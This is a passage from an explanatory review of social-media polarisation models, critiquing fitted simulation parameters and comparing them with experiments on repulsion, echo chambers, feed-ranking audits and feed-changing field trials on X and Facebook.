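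If so, 0.272 isn't really an upper bound. Adding about 83,000 posts that nobody retweeted, roughly four for every recorded cascade, would raise it to 0.658. That number of posts seems possible for Twitter, but then the bound can't confirm the fitted value for vaccines.

The two fits also imply very different feeds on the same platform. These are the delivery probabilities for the fitted values of φ:

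| Gap between author and follower | Brexit | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The Brexit feed hides nearly all posts between people who agree, while the vaccine feed delivers nearly all of them. This is probably because φ adjusts how far posts travel in the simulation, and the search selected whichever value gave the right cascade sizes. Twitter may have changed between 2016 and 2018, and the debates were different, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a complete reversal.

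The opinion steps are very large. In their earlier model, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a step of 0.1 because larger steps made the distribution of opinions less well defined and smaller ones slowed the simulation. The vaccine step is 0.724, so three posts can move a user from one end of the scale to the other. A user at 0.2 who reacts against a single post at 0.6 moves to −0.52, on the other side of the debate.

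The number of rounds is within 2% of its upper limit in both fits, so a better fit may lie outside the permitted range. Even at nearly 650,000 rounds, the average user gets only 84 chances to post in the Brexit simulation and 45 in the vaccine one. Users in the vaccine simulation post only about 30,000 new items, although the real data contain 43,923 cascades. The KS distance doesn't penalise this shortfall because it depends only on the proportion of cascades of each size.

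The preprint gives further reasons to treat the individual settings with caution. The search tested each combination with a single run and may not have found the best one. For Brexit, the fitted µ and φ were fairly stable across different lengths of memory list, but the step and the number of rounds were not. For vaccines, only φ was stable. It therefore doesn't seem possible to estimate reliably from cascade sizes how far a post moves a reader, which is a serious problem if the aim is to learn about polarisation.

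### Polarisation in the fitted simulations

The settings that reproduce real cascades also polarise the simulated users, with BC above 5/9 in both cases. Oliveira and colleagues find this interesting, but the search used no data on opinions, and large steps alone can raise BC.

When items of every opinion reach users equally often, a step of 0.1 leaves opinions almost evenly spread, with a BC close to 5/9 (0.56). With a step of 0.724, each post is still equally likely to move a user up or down, but users often reach an end of the scale and stop there. If they always take the full step, the published rules imply that half of them are at −1 or 1 at any time and that BC is 0.61. The result is almost the same if users who move towards an item stop when they reach it.

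The vaccine simulation's BC of 0.623 is barely higher than that. It could therefore be mostly a side effect of the step size, with little contribution from the feed, the posting rule or the supply of new content. The step size can't explain the Brexit result, because the same calculation gives only 0.58 for a step of 0.373, while the reported BC is 0.892. But BC ignores the relative size of the camps, so without the balance measure it isn't clear whether the Brexit simulation ended with two camps of similar size or a large majority and a few dissenters.

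The Brexit debate had seven times the innovation probability of the vaccine debate and a much higher BC, the opposite of what we would expect if scarce new content increased polarisation. This isn't a proper test, because φ, the step and the network also differ between the two.

As a check, Oliveira and colleagues note that the vaccine simulation's BC falls within the range of 0.60 to 0.67 that an earlier study found in real data. Those figures come from Twitter users in the United States discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control, so they are a poor guide to Italians discussing vaccines. A much better test would be to compare the simulated opinions with those in the two cascade datasets, which include opinions for either users or posts.

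### Comparisons with measured opinions

The American figures come from Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, who compared their earlier model with Twitter networks on Obamacare (8,703 users), gun control (3,963) and abortion (7,401). They inferred users' opinions from the political leaning of news organisations. The Twitter networks had a similar BC to the simulations with rewiring, but their camps were less equal in size. The abortion network matched the simulations most closely.

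The comparison with example simulations was informal, and no program searched for the best settings. The paper's example is an echo chamber that formed under the unrealistic rule of indiscriminate posting. The networks were also very different. Users in the abortion data followed an average of 315 others in the network, whereas the simulated users had about eight friends.

Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022), in *The drivers of online polarization*, compared models with data more systematically. They used data on the opinions of Facebook users discussing vaccines, Twitter users discussing abortion, and Reddit and Gab users discussing politics and news. For each platform, they compared the real neighbour map, which plots each user's opinion against the average opinion of their neighbours, with the maps that three models produced.

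The first model was the earlier one by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues. In the second, by Baumann and colleagues, users mostly interact with similar people and push one another towards the extremes. The third was the paper's own model, in which the feed shows users only accounts within a certain distance of their opinion and can shift this range towards the nearer end of the opinion scale. Users in this model move towards the average of what they see and never away from it.

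Valensise and colleagues scored each match with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. They tried 900 combinations of settings for their model and applied the same procedure to the other models. No model fitted all four platforms well. Baumann and colleagues' model generally did well but failed to reproduce the extreme division on Facebook. Valensise and colleagues report that their own model captured extreme polarisation better than the others, so modelling the most divided platform didn't require repulsion.

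The model of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did best on Reddit and Twitter. Oliveira and colleagues take this to mean that it fitted Twitter better than competing models did, but the wording could also mean that it fitted these two platforms better than it fitted the others. Its closest matches had similar values of φ and usually included rewiring. The matches for Reddit used conflicting posting more often than the other rules, even though opinions there weren't polarised.

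Many different settings fitted almost equally well in all three models, so it is risky to infer how a platform's feed works from the fitted settings. Valensise and colleagues therefore looked at the best 5% of combinations for each platform instead of only the best one. A model can also match final opinions quite easily if its starting opinions are close to them. In their own model, the search could also vary the shape of the starting distribution of opinions, and for Reddit and Gab this shape mattered more than the feed.

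None of this tests the effect of µ, because every item in the earlier model is new. Matching a snapshot of opinions also can't show how people came to hold them, which requires observing people before and after they read something.

### Evidence that opposing posts repel people

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues cited *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) when they introduced repulsion. The paper reports a field experiment with Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017, 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans answered ten policy questions, which placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

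A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about what the account had posted. About 65% of the invited Democrats and 57% of the invited Republicans agreed to follow it. Everyone then took the original survey again.

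| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of being invited | 0.12 points more conservative | 0.02 points more liberal |
| Estimated effect on those who answered every weekly question correctly | 0.60 points more conservative | 0.14 points more liberal |
| Statistically significant | Yes | No |

The Republican result is what we would expect from repulsion, and the estimated effect was larger among more attentive people. However, only 53 Republicans answered every question correctly, so the 0.60 estimate is much less certain than the 0.12 estimate.

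The measured effects are small compared with those in the model. The shift of 0.12 points is equivalent to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the model, with a step of 0.1, a single item 1.4 away from a reader produces a shift of that size on average, whereas the participants who followed the account had about 700 messages to read. Many participants probably ignored most of the messages, but real users do that too, and the model assumes that every delivered post moves its reader.

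Bail and colleagues also couldn't identify why Republicans became more conservative. They note that the cause might have been more exposure to politics in general, or to messages from women and ethnic minorities, rather than to opposing views. The accounts belonged to prominent people and organisations, so a dislike of elites may have contributed. They warn against assuming that exposure to opposing views increases polarisation in every setting.

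The experiment didn't test the model's rule directly either. Its participants received a mix of moderate and extreme messages, and the main results don't relate each person's reaction to how far a particular message was from their own opinion. The rule also treats both sides of the scale alike, whereas the experiment found a clear effect on only one side.

*Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* suggests, from the wider evidence, that contact with opponents doesn't moderate people's views online, although it often does in person. This doesn't necessarily mean that online contact pushes people further from their opponents. Other field experiments have had different results from Bail and colleagues' experiment. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced affective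 polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable change in ideological extremity when users saw more from the other side.

Some studies have also reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting a factual error strengthens the mistaken belief. A well-known example is the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that two later studies failed to replicate these findings. They distinguish such corrections from their own experiment, which exposed people to opposing political messages for a month.

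### Evidence against general repulsion

In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested the relationship between distance and opinion change more directly. In their first experiment, 89 students in the Netherlands gave their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed them another person's opinion on one of these issues and asked for their own again. Each student did this several times with different people and issues, giving 617 observations.

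The students moved further towards the other person when the initial gap was larger. The fitted equation implies a move of about 10 points towards someone 50 points away and 17 points towards someone 80 points away. On the scale from −1 to 1, the second case is a gap of 1.6 and a move of 0.34. For that gap, the model with a step of 0.1 predicts an average move of 0.06 away from the other person. Some students moved away, but mostly when the two opinions were very close.

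The second experiment, with 100 participants and 850 interactions, tested whether people move away from someone they dislike. In about half of the interactions, participants could learn that their partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a game or had sent them an insulting message. This is how they responded after seeing their partner's opinion:

| Response | Ordinary partner | Disliked partner |
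|---|---|---|
| Moved towards partner | 35% | 33% |
| No change | 58% | 58% |
| Moved away from partner | 7% | 9% |

After participants had also exchanged persuasive messages, 54% in each condition had moved towards their partner's opinion, and still fewer than 10% had moved away. In the model, readers in the middle of the opinion scale never ignore a post, and a third of all readers would move away from a post's opinion if readers' and posts' opinions were spread evenly across the scale.

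These results also count against bounded confidence, in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. Participants were most likely to keep their opinion unchanged when the gap was small, and about 51% did so for both medium and large gaps.

The experiments are a limited guide to political arguments online. The participants were mostly students, who could assume that their partners were students at the same university. The interactions were anonymous, and Takács and colleagues deliberately avoided any mention of groups. Their attempt to create dislike only lowered the average rating of partners from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still slightly positive. A Republican reading a Democratic politician on Twitter, by contrast, has a group to defend and may already detest the author. Repulsion could depend on such hostility and have little to do with the distance between opinions.

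*Polarization on Social Media* is closer to the relevant setting. Its participants, recruited through Facebook, gave their opinions before and after reading arguments from different ideological positions. Their opinions generally moved towards the arguments they read. There was weak evidence of repulsion, but only when the disagreement was very large. In the paper's simulation, which used these estimated reactions, less personalised feeds reduced polarisation.

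Another possibility is that distant posts still attract people, but only slightly. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes older persuasion experiments in which opinion change increased with distance up to a point and then declined. This differs from the steady increase in the first experiment of Takács and colleagues, but neither pattern involves repulsion.

Repulsion is unusually strong in the model. Starnini and colleagues note that models with continuous opinions typically apply repulsion only when opinions differ by more than a threshold. In Oliveira and colleagues' model, readers can be repelled even by items broadly on their own side.

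### Why repulsion is hard to detect

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually know whom someone follows but not which posts they read. Many studies therefore compare a person's opinion with the average opinion of all their contacts, which can make attraction look like repulsion. Suppose a user whose opinion is 0 follows accounts at 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5, which average −0.2. If the user reads only the first account and moves to 0.1, they have moved towards what they read but away from the average.

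A general trend can have a similar effect. If news events push everyone to the right during a study, people on the right will seem to be reacting against their left-wing contacts even if those contacts have no influence on them. Control groups, like the one in Bail and colleagues' experiment, help rule this out.

Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, tried to account for these problems statistically. They assumed that a person responds to one contact at a time and often doesn't respond at all. The data rarely record whether someone responded or to whom, so they considered every possibility and weighted each by how well it explained the observed change. They fitted 15 datasets with several rules of influence, including averaging, bounded confidence, and attraction that turns into repulsion at larger distances.

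Allowing for unobserved attention improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets, usually by far more than the choice of influence rule did. On more than half of the datasets, it also changed the conclusion about whether the response to distance was linear. This makes earlier claims for or against repulsion less reliable when they come from data that don't record what people read, but it doesn't rule repulsion out.

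Thompson and colleagues also note that in many controlled experiments the most common response is no change. This may be a bigger problem for Oliveira and colleagues' model than the uncertainty about repulsion, since its users react to nearly every post they receive. Ignoring posts would only slow the simulation down if it were equally common at all distances, but it would change the results if people mostly ignored the kind of posts that repel the model's users.

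### Which results depend on repulsion

The following calculations use the published rules, except that readers who would recoil from an item don't react to it. For example, a reader 1.5 away from an item still has a 25% chance of moving towards it, but otherwise stays put.

Without repulsion, the model loses its neutral baseline, in which items spread evenly over the scale have no average effect on anyone away from the ends. The same items would instead pull a user at 0.5 towards the centre by an average of 0.025 per item. A plentiful, unfiltered supply of new content would then produce agreement around 0 even if users posted indiscriminately.

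The change is even larger for a single item that users keep reposting. In the original model, a user at −1 who receives only an item at 0.9 takes an average of 590,000 deliveries to reach it. Without repulsion, the average is 71.

Without repulsion, nobody would unfollow anyone either, because users in this model can unfollow an author only after recoiling from a post. The echo chambers that formed at µ = 0.1 therefore also depend on repulsion to trigger unfollowing. *Segregation Before Polarization* obtained a similar result with reposting and no repulsion, but its users can unfollow authors whose posts they reject without recoiling.

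The difference between the posting rules also depends on repulsion. In the experiment that started with two extreme camps, plentiful new content reunited aligned posters but not conflicting posters. The next table gives the average movement towards the centre per new item when everyone in a camp has the same opinion.

| Opinion shared by the camp | Conflicting, with repulsion | Conflicting, without | Aligned, with repulsion | Aligned, without |
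|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Without repulsion, camps of conflicting posters drift inwards at about the same rate as camps of aligned posters. Conflicting posters share opposing items to attack them, but these items no longer push followers outwards and sometimes even persuade them. More new content should then reunite both kinds of camp, as long as the feed delivers enough posts.

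Weaker repulsion would have a similar effect. The table shows zeros because attraction and repulsion cancel when the chance of recoiling is half the gap. If half of the people who recoil didn't react instead, a camp of conflicting posters at 0.8 would drift inwards by 0.015 per item. There would also be an inward drift if people recoiled only from very large disagreements, as the evidence in *Polarization on Social Media* suggests. So the claim that new content can't undo polarisation among conflicting posters holds only if repulsion is about as strong and as general as the model assumes, and the experiments give little reason to expect that.

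Other results would hold. Aligned posters would still come together when new content is plentiful, slightly faster than before. Two separate communities could still settle on different items when new content is scarce, because each would mostly receive its own items. The camps at −1 and 1 would stay where they are when φ = π/2, since people can't react to posts they never receive.

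## What experiments and audits of real feeds show

Researchers study real feeds by recording what platforms show their users, or by changing some users' feeds and surveying those users afterwards. The records show that like-minded clusters are common, that extreme echo chambers are less common, and that the ranking on X favours divisive posts. The experiments have mostly found small changes in attitudes, or none. Their results are hard to compare with those of the simulations, because the experiments mainly measure averages, while the simulations predict the shape of the whole distribution of opinions.

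### How common echo chambers are

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 129 studies of social media in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. They counted 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support.

Whether a study finds echo chambers depends heavily on its method. Studies that use platform data to map links between users often find like-minded clusters, while surveys that cover everything people read and watch, including newspapers and television, tend not to find echo chambers. Both findings can be right, because someone who retweets only allies on Twitter may still come across opposing views elsewhere.

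Whether a study finds divided communities also depends on which network it examines. Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found them among Hungarian Twitter users and the accounts they followed, but not in the equivalent Polish network. Another study found divisions in one Twitter network of Catalan parliamentarians, but not in their retweet network.

Not all of the 76 supportive studies show echo chambers as the simulations define them. That definition also requires two separate peaks of opinion, and a cluster of like-minded users can exist without an opposing cluster. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that journals may prefer positive findings. The count is therefore a poor estimate of how common echo chambers are.

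*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* gives a more direct measure because it uses records of what people saw. It covers American adults who used Facebook at least once a month in mid-2020. Facebook's classifier estimated each user's political leaning, and estimated the leaning of each page and group from its audience.

The median Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources, 14.7% from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources without a clear leaning. Like-minded sources supplied more than three quarters of the content for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%. So only a minority of users had feeds anything like those in the earlier example of two echo chambers, where nine in ten of the accounts a user follows belong to their own camp.

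Politics also made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. 29% of users got more than three quarters of their political content from like-minded sources. These figures reflect both people's choice of friends and pages and Facebook's ranking, so we can't tell from them how much of the imbalance the ranking caused.

Comparisons between platforms are less consistent. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) reports stronger ideological clustering on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok than on Reddit and Gab, where personalisation is weak or absent. But *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) cites research describing Gab as a largely far-right platform with strong echo chamber characteristics.

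The two descriptions of Gab may refer to different things. If nearly everyone on a platform is on the same side, a map of its users shows one cluster, which would count as consensus in the simulations. The division is then between that platform and others. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* also cites work that found Bluesky more politically uniform than mainstream platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026), which compares platforms during the 2020 and 2024 American elections, attributes fragmentation to this kind of sorting.

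Users in Oliveira and colleagues' model can't sort themselves this way because they can unfollow accounts but can't leave the network. The model therefore can't produce two platforms whose users agree among themselves but disagree with users of the other platform.

### What ranking amplifies

An audit of a feed compares what the ranking shows people with a baseline. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter in February 2023. The study collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users. The ranking favoured posts users seemed likely to engage with. The baseline was the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets without knowing which feed they came from.

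The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the baseline, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
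| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking therefore promoted political tweets that people said they didn't particularly want. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that participants most wanted to see. It was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side as Twitter's feed did.

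A feed can therefore become less hostile and more one-sided at the same time. Oliveira and colleagues' receiving filter can't represent this because it doesn't depend on what posts contain.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, audited the same platform in the summer of 2023, after Twitter had become X. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds. The chronological feed was the baseline for the ranked feed, "For you", which includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

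Compared with this baseline, conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed and liberal posts 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear and entertainment posts also gained, while posts by news organisations were 58% less likely to appear. The typical gain for conservative posts was only 2.9 percentage points, but they made up a larger share of the political posts seen by both Democrats and other users.

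In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked only at posts from accounts that people already followed and asked which of these the ranked feed promoted. This separates the effect of ranking from the effect of adding strangers' posts. Their 715 American participants, recruited in September and October 2024, answered questions about their personal values, such as tradition and concern for others. A language model identified the values expressed in the posts.

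People tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values (average correlation 0.30), but their values correlated negatively with those the ranking promoted (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats those posts went slightly against their values on average. X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who replies to argue may receive more of what they argue with. The explanation is untested, and replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement.

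Conflicting posting is partly similar, since users pass on items they oppose. In the simulation, this affects only what their followers receive, whereas on X, replying to a post may also change what the user who replied receives next.

Some feeds also favour particular authors regardless of what they write. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, examined 1,366 custom feeds on Bluesky, where users can build ranking systems for others to use. They compared sets of posts with the same text, published by different authors at about the same time. In a third of the sets, one post appeared in a feed's top 50 while another didn't. Authors new to a feed got less exposure, and they lost 74% of direct comparisons even when they had more followers than the competing author.

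This complicates the idea of increasing the supply of new content. In Oliveira and colleagues' model, a new item is equally likely to be delivered whether or not its author has posted before. On feeds like these, increasing the supply might mostly add posts from established authors.

Algorithmic ranking also influences the chronological baseline. People often follow accounts they found through a ranked feed, and authors may tailor their posts to the ranking. Milli and colleagues acknowledge both problems. If ranking has already made the accounts people follow more divisive, a comparison with the chronological feed understates ranking's total effect.

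### A feedback loop with real participants

Audits show what ranking selects at one moment, but simulations such as Davidson and Ye's concern a feedback loop in which people's reactions change the ranking, which changes what they see. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues reproduced this loop with real people.

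They first gave 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten news articles, two from each of five political positions. People favoured articles from their own side and those near the top of the list. Each place higher made a click about 9% more likely, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. About half of the people with strong views would like or share the article they had clicked, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

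Another 1,534 people then used lists of articles that changed as participants clicked. In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list, and each click added one point to an article's popularity. In the other version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists, and a like or share added 100 points on top of the one for the click.

In the neutral version, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of 10, which fits Davidson and Ye's finding that a shared popularity ranking can favour moderate content. In the version with separate left-wing and right-wing lists, centrist articles fell to 3.9 on the left-wing list and 5.5 on the right-wing list. Strongly right-wing articles averaged 3.2 on the right-wing list, compared with 7.7 on the neutral one. Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side.

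The simulation predicted these differences well, with a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and observed results across four topics and both versions. But each topic and version had only three separate runs, too few for a significant result when each run counts as one observation. The experiment also changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so only the simulation can separate their effects. It suggests that personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation.

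This is good evidence that a feed can push the content two groups consume further apart. But D'Ignazi and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed, so a model that correctly predicts how clicks reshape a feed can still be wrong about how the feed affects people.

### Switching ranking off and on

Around the 2020 American election, academics and Meta ran the largest early experiments on attitudes, using Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months.

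The participants' feeds changed substantially, with more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also contained less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant change in issue or affective polarisation.

The experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* kept the feed's ranking but demoted all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Among 23,377 users, like-minded sources made up an average of 36.2% of content in the treated group and 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources without a clear leaning rather than sources with opposing leanings.

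After up to three months, the changed feed had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Extremity is the most relevant of these outcomes to the simulations, because average extremity would have risen if people had moved towards both ends of the scale, even if their average opinion had stayed the same.

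Both experiments weakened or removed something that had influenced people for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the opposite change. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of participants were using the chronological one before the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 participants.

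The effects of switching, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Index of attitudes to policy and current events (positive = more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of followed accounts | +0.17 | +0.01, not significant |

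Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. The changes seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

New follows may explain why turning ranking off didn't reverse the effect. The ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it.

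Participants had chosen their original feed themselves, which weakens the comparison because those who started with the chronological one may have reacted differently for other reasons. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't explain the asymmetry, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

In the simulations, too, a temporary feed setting can have lasting effects through the network. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, users can rewire their connections by following accounts whose posts are recommended to them. This is closer to what happened on X than the random replacements in Oliveira and colleagues' model.

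### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the tone of feeds rather than their political balance. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users of X, and the changes began after three days. *Science* published it in 2025 under another title.

A browser extension sent each participant's ranked feed to a language model to identify political posts that expressed hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. For some participants, the extension moved these posts far down the feed. For others, it added more of them, chosen to match the participant's own politics. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

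Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did on a 100-point feeling thermometer, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees. About three quarters of participants did not notice the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

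Moving posts down the feed reduced exposure to them by 91%, while inserting posts increased it by only 23%. The two changes still had similar effects, which suggests that the response isn't proportional to the change in exposure, but the margins of error are wide enough that the similarity could also be chance.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment that tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. The changes lasted up to six months around the 2024 election. They included promoting compassionate or carefully reasoned posts, replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and showing posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

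Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. The experiment detected no change in empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

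The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, but only two were significant individually. One of these two rankings promoted constructive posts and moved hostile ones down, which reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, although the difference between these two rankings could be due to chance. The overall result is significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than if it had been the only one. Its similarity to the result of Piccardi and colleagues makes it more credible.

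Tone matters in these experiments, and models that treat a post as only a number leave it out. The simulation with language models described earlier represents the experiments better, because a dismissive sentence in it made readers less willing to move towards an author.

### Removing reposts and adding news

No experiment has changed a platform's rate of new content the way Oliveira and colleagues change µ. The closest is another of the 2020 Meta experiments, in which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023).

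Users whose feeds had reshares removed saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked less and knew less about current events. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, removing reshares did not significantly affect political polarisation or any measure of individual political attitudes.

This may not contradict the idea that recirculated content divides people, because the Facebook experiment differed from raising µ. Raising µ replaces reposts with items from the whole opinion scale, whereas on Facebook other posts filled the feed, many of which presumably had nothing to do with politics. The participants' friends also went on seeing and resharing posts as before.

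The model's published rules show how much this last difference could matter. Suppose a camp of aligned posters has settled at 0.8 because its members keep reposting an item with that opinion. If the feed stops showing reposts to one member, that member sees only new items from the others and drifts towards the centre, but only to about 0.66, because everyone they follow is still at 0.8 and posts accordingly. If the feed stops showing reposts to everyone, the others' posts become more moderate too, and the whole camp keeps moving towards the centre.

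A perfect experiment on single users would therefore measure a shift of 0.14, less than a fifth of the shift the same change would eventually cause across the platform. With conflicting posting, it would measure no average shift, because the effects of the camp's new items cancel out. So the null result for reshares is compatible with the model under at least one of its posting rules.

One of the five rankings Stray and colleagues tested comes closer to adding content from outside. It filled up to 15% of the feed with news articles on topics that interested the user, drawn from 95 reliable sources across the political spectrum. This reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest effect of the five rankings.

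The direction of the effect is consistent with the claim that outside content can reduce polarisation, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers chose the sources for their quality, whereas the model's new items are random. The study also measured dislike of the other party rather than distance between opinions. Participants knew no more about the news than the control group, so it isn't clear that they absorbed much from the articles.

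### Whether the experiments test the models

None of these outcomes is the same as a split into two peaks. If everyone's opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, the bimodality coefficient wouldn't change. If mostly Republicans and independents moved, as may have happened on X, the parties would end up slightly further apart, but opinions might still form a single peak. The effects on affective polarisation are even harder to compare with Oliveira and colleagues' model, which covers only opinions on an issue.

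The null results do count against the model in one important respect, because they suggest that it exaggerates how strongly people react to posts. If opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1, 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.07 on that scale. Seven weeks of ranked posts on X therefore had a smaller average effect than a single post in the simulation, which usually shifts an opinion by 0.1. On Facebook, three months of seeing less from like-minded sources changed extremity by less than that, if at all.

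If real posts moved people as simulated posts do, the experiments would have been long enough to show large changes, because these would appear within a few weeks. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 32% of them political, or roughly 350 political posts in the seven days when their feeds differed. A simulated user receives about 250 posts in the run that produced echo chambers at µ = 0.1.

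A reasonable defence of the model's long-run results is that people ignore most posts and the rest move them only a little. If the average movement were a hundredth as large, the same total drift would take 25,000 posts, or about 500 days at 50 political posts a day. However, this defence means giving up the step size used in the simulations, and the much larger ones in the versions fitted to Twitter data.

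The main reasons to think these trials can't test the models are who took part and whose feeds changed. Almost all participants had used ranked feeds for years, so they had already chosen whom to follow, partly through those feeds, and may already have held the opinions that ranking encourages. On X, turning ranking on had a detectable effect but turning it off did not, so the null results from Meta don't rule out that ranking had already influenced users.

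Some simulations also predict that a division can outlast its cause. In Oliveira and colleagues' simulated experiment with two extreme camps, plentiful new content did not reunite conflicting posters. Such lasting division could explain why a trial finds no effect among people who already disagree.

Changing feeds for a small sample doesn't change what everyone else posts. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for all users, because less polarised people would share less polarising posts and authors would adapt to the new incentives. They think six months was probably long enough for individuals to adjust fully. In the model, however, an individual who has fully adjusted can still be far from where the whole population would end up if every feed changed, as the example with hidden reposts shows.

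Effects on the whole population, though, needn't be larger or even go in the same direction. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user a chronological feed. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but rose in about a third of the simulated cases. The simulation doesn't measure opinions, and it lets users see only accounts they had already retweeted.

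Relying too much on these limitations is risky, because a model that can fit every result by changing the posting rule, the starting opinions or the time scale gains little support from any of them. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) presents a model with repulsion as a possible explanation for Bail and colleagues' result, but acknowledges that the mixed record of field experiments doesn't establish the model's mechanism.

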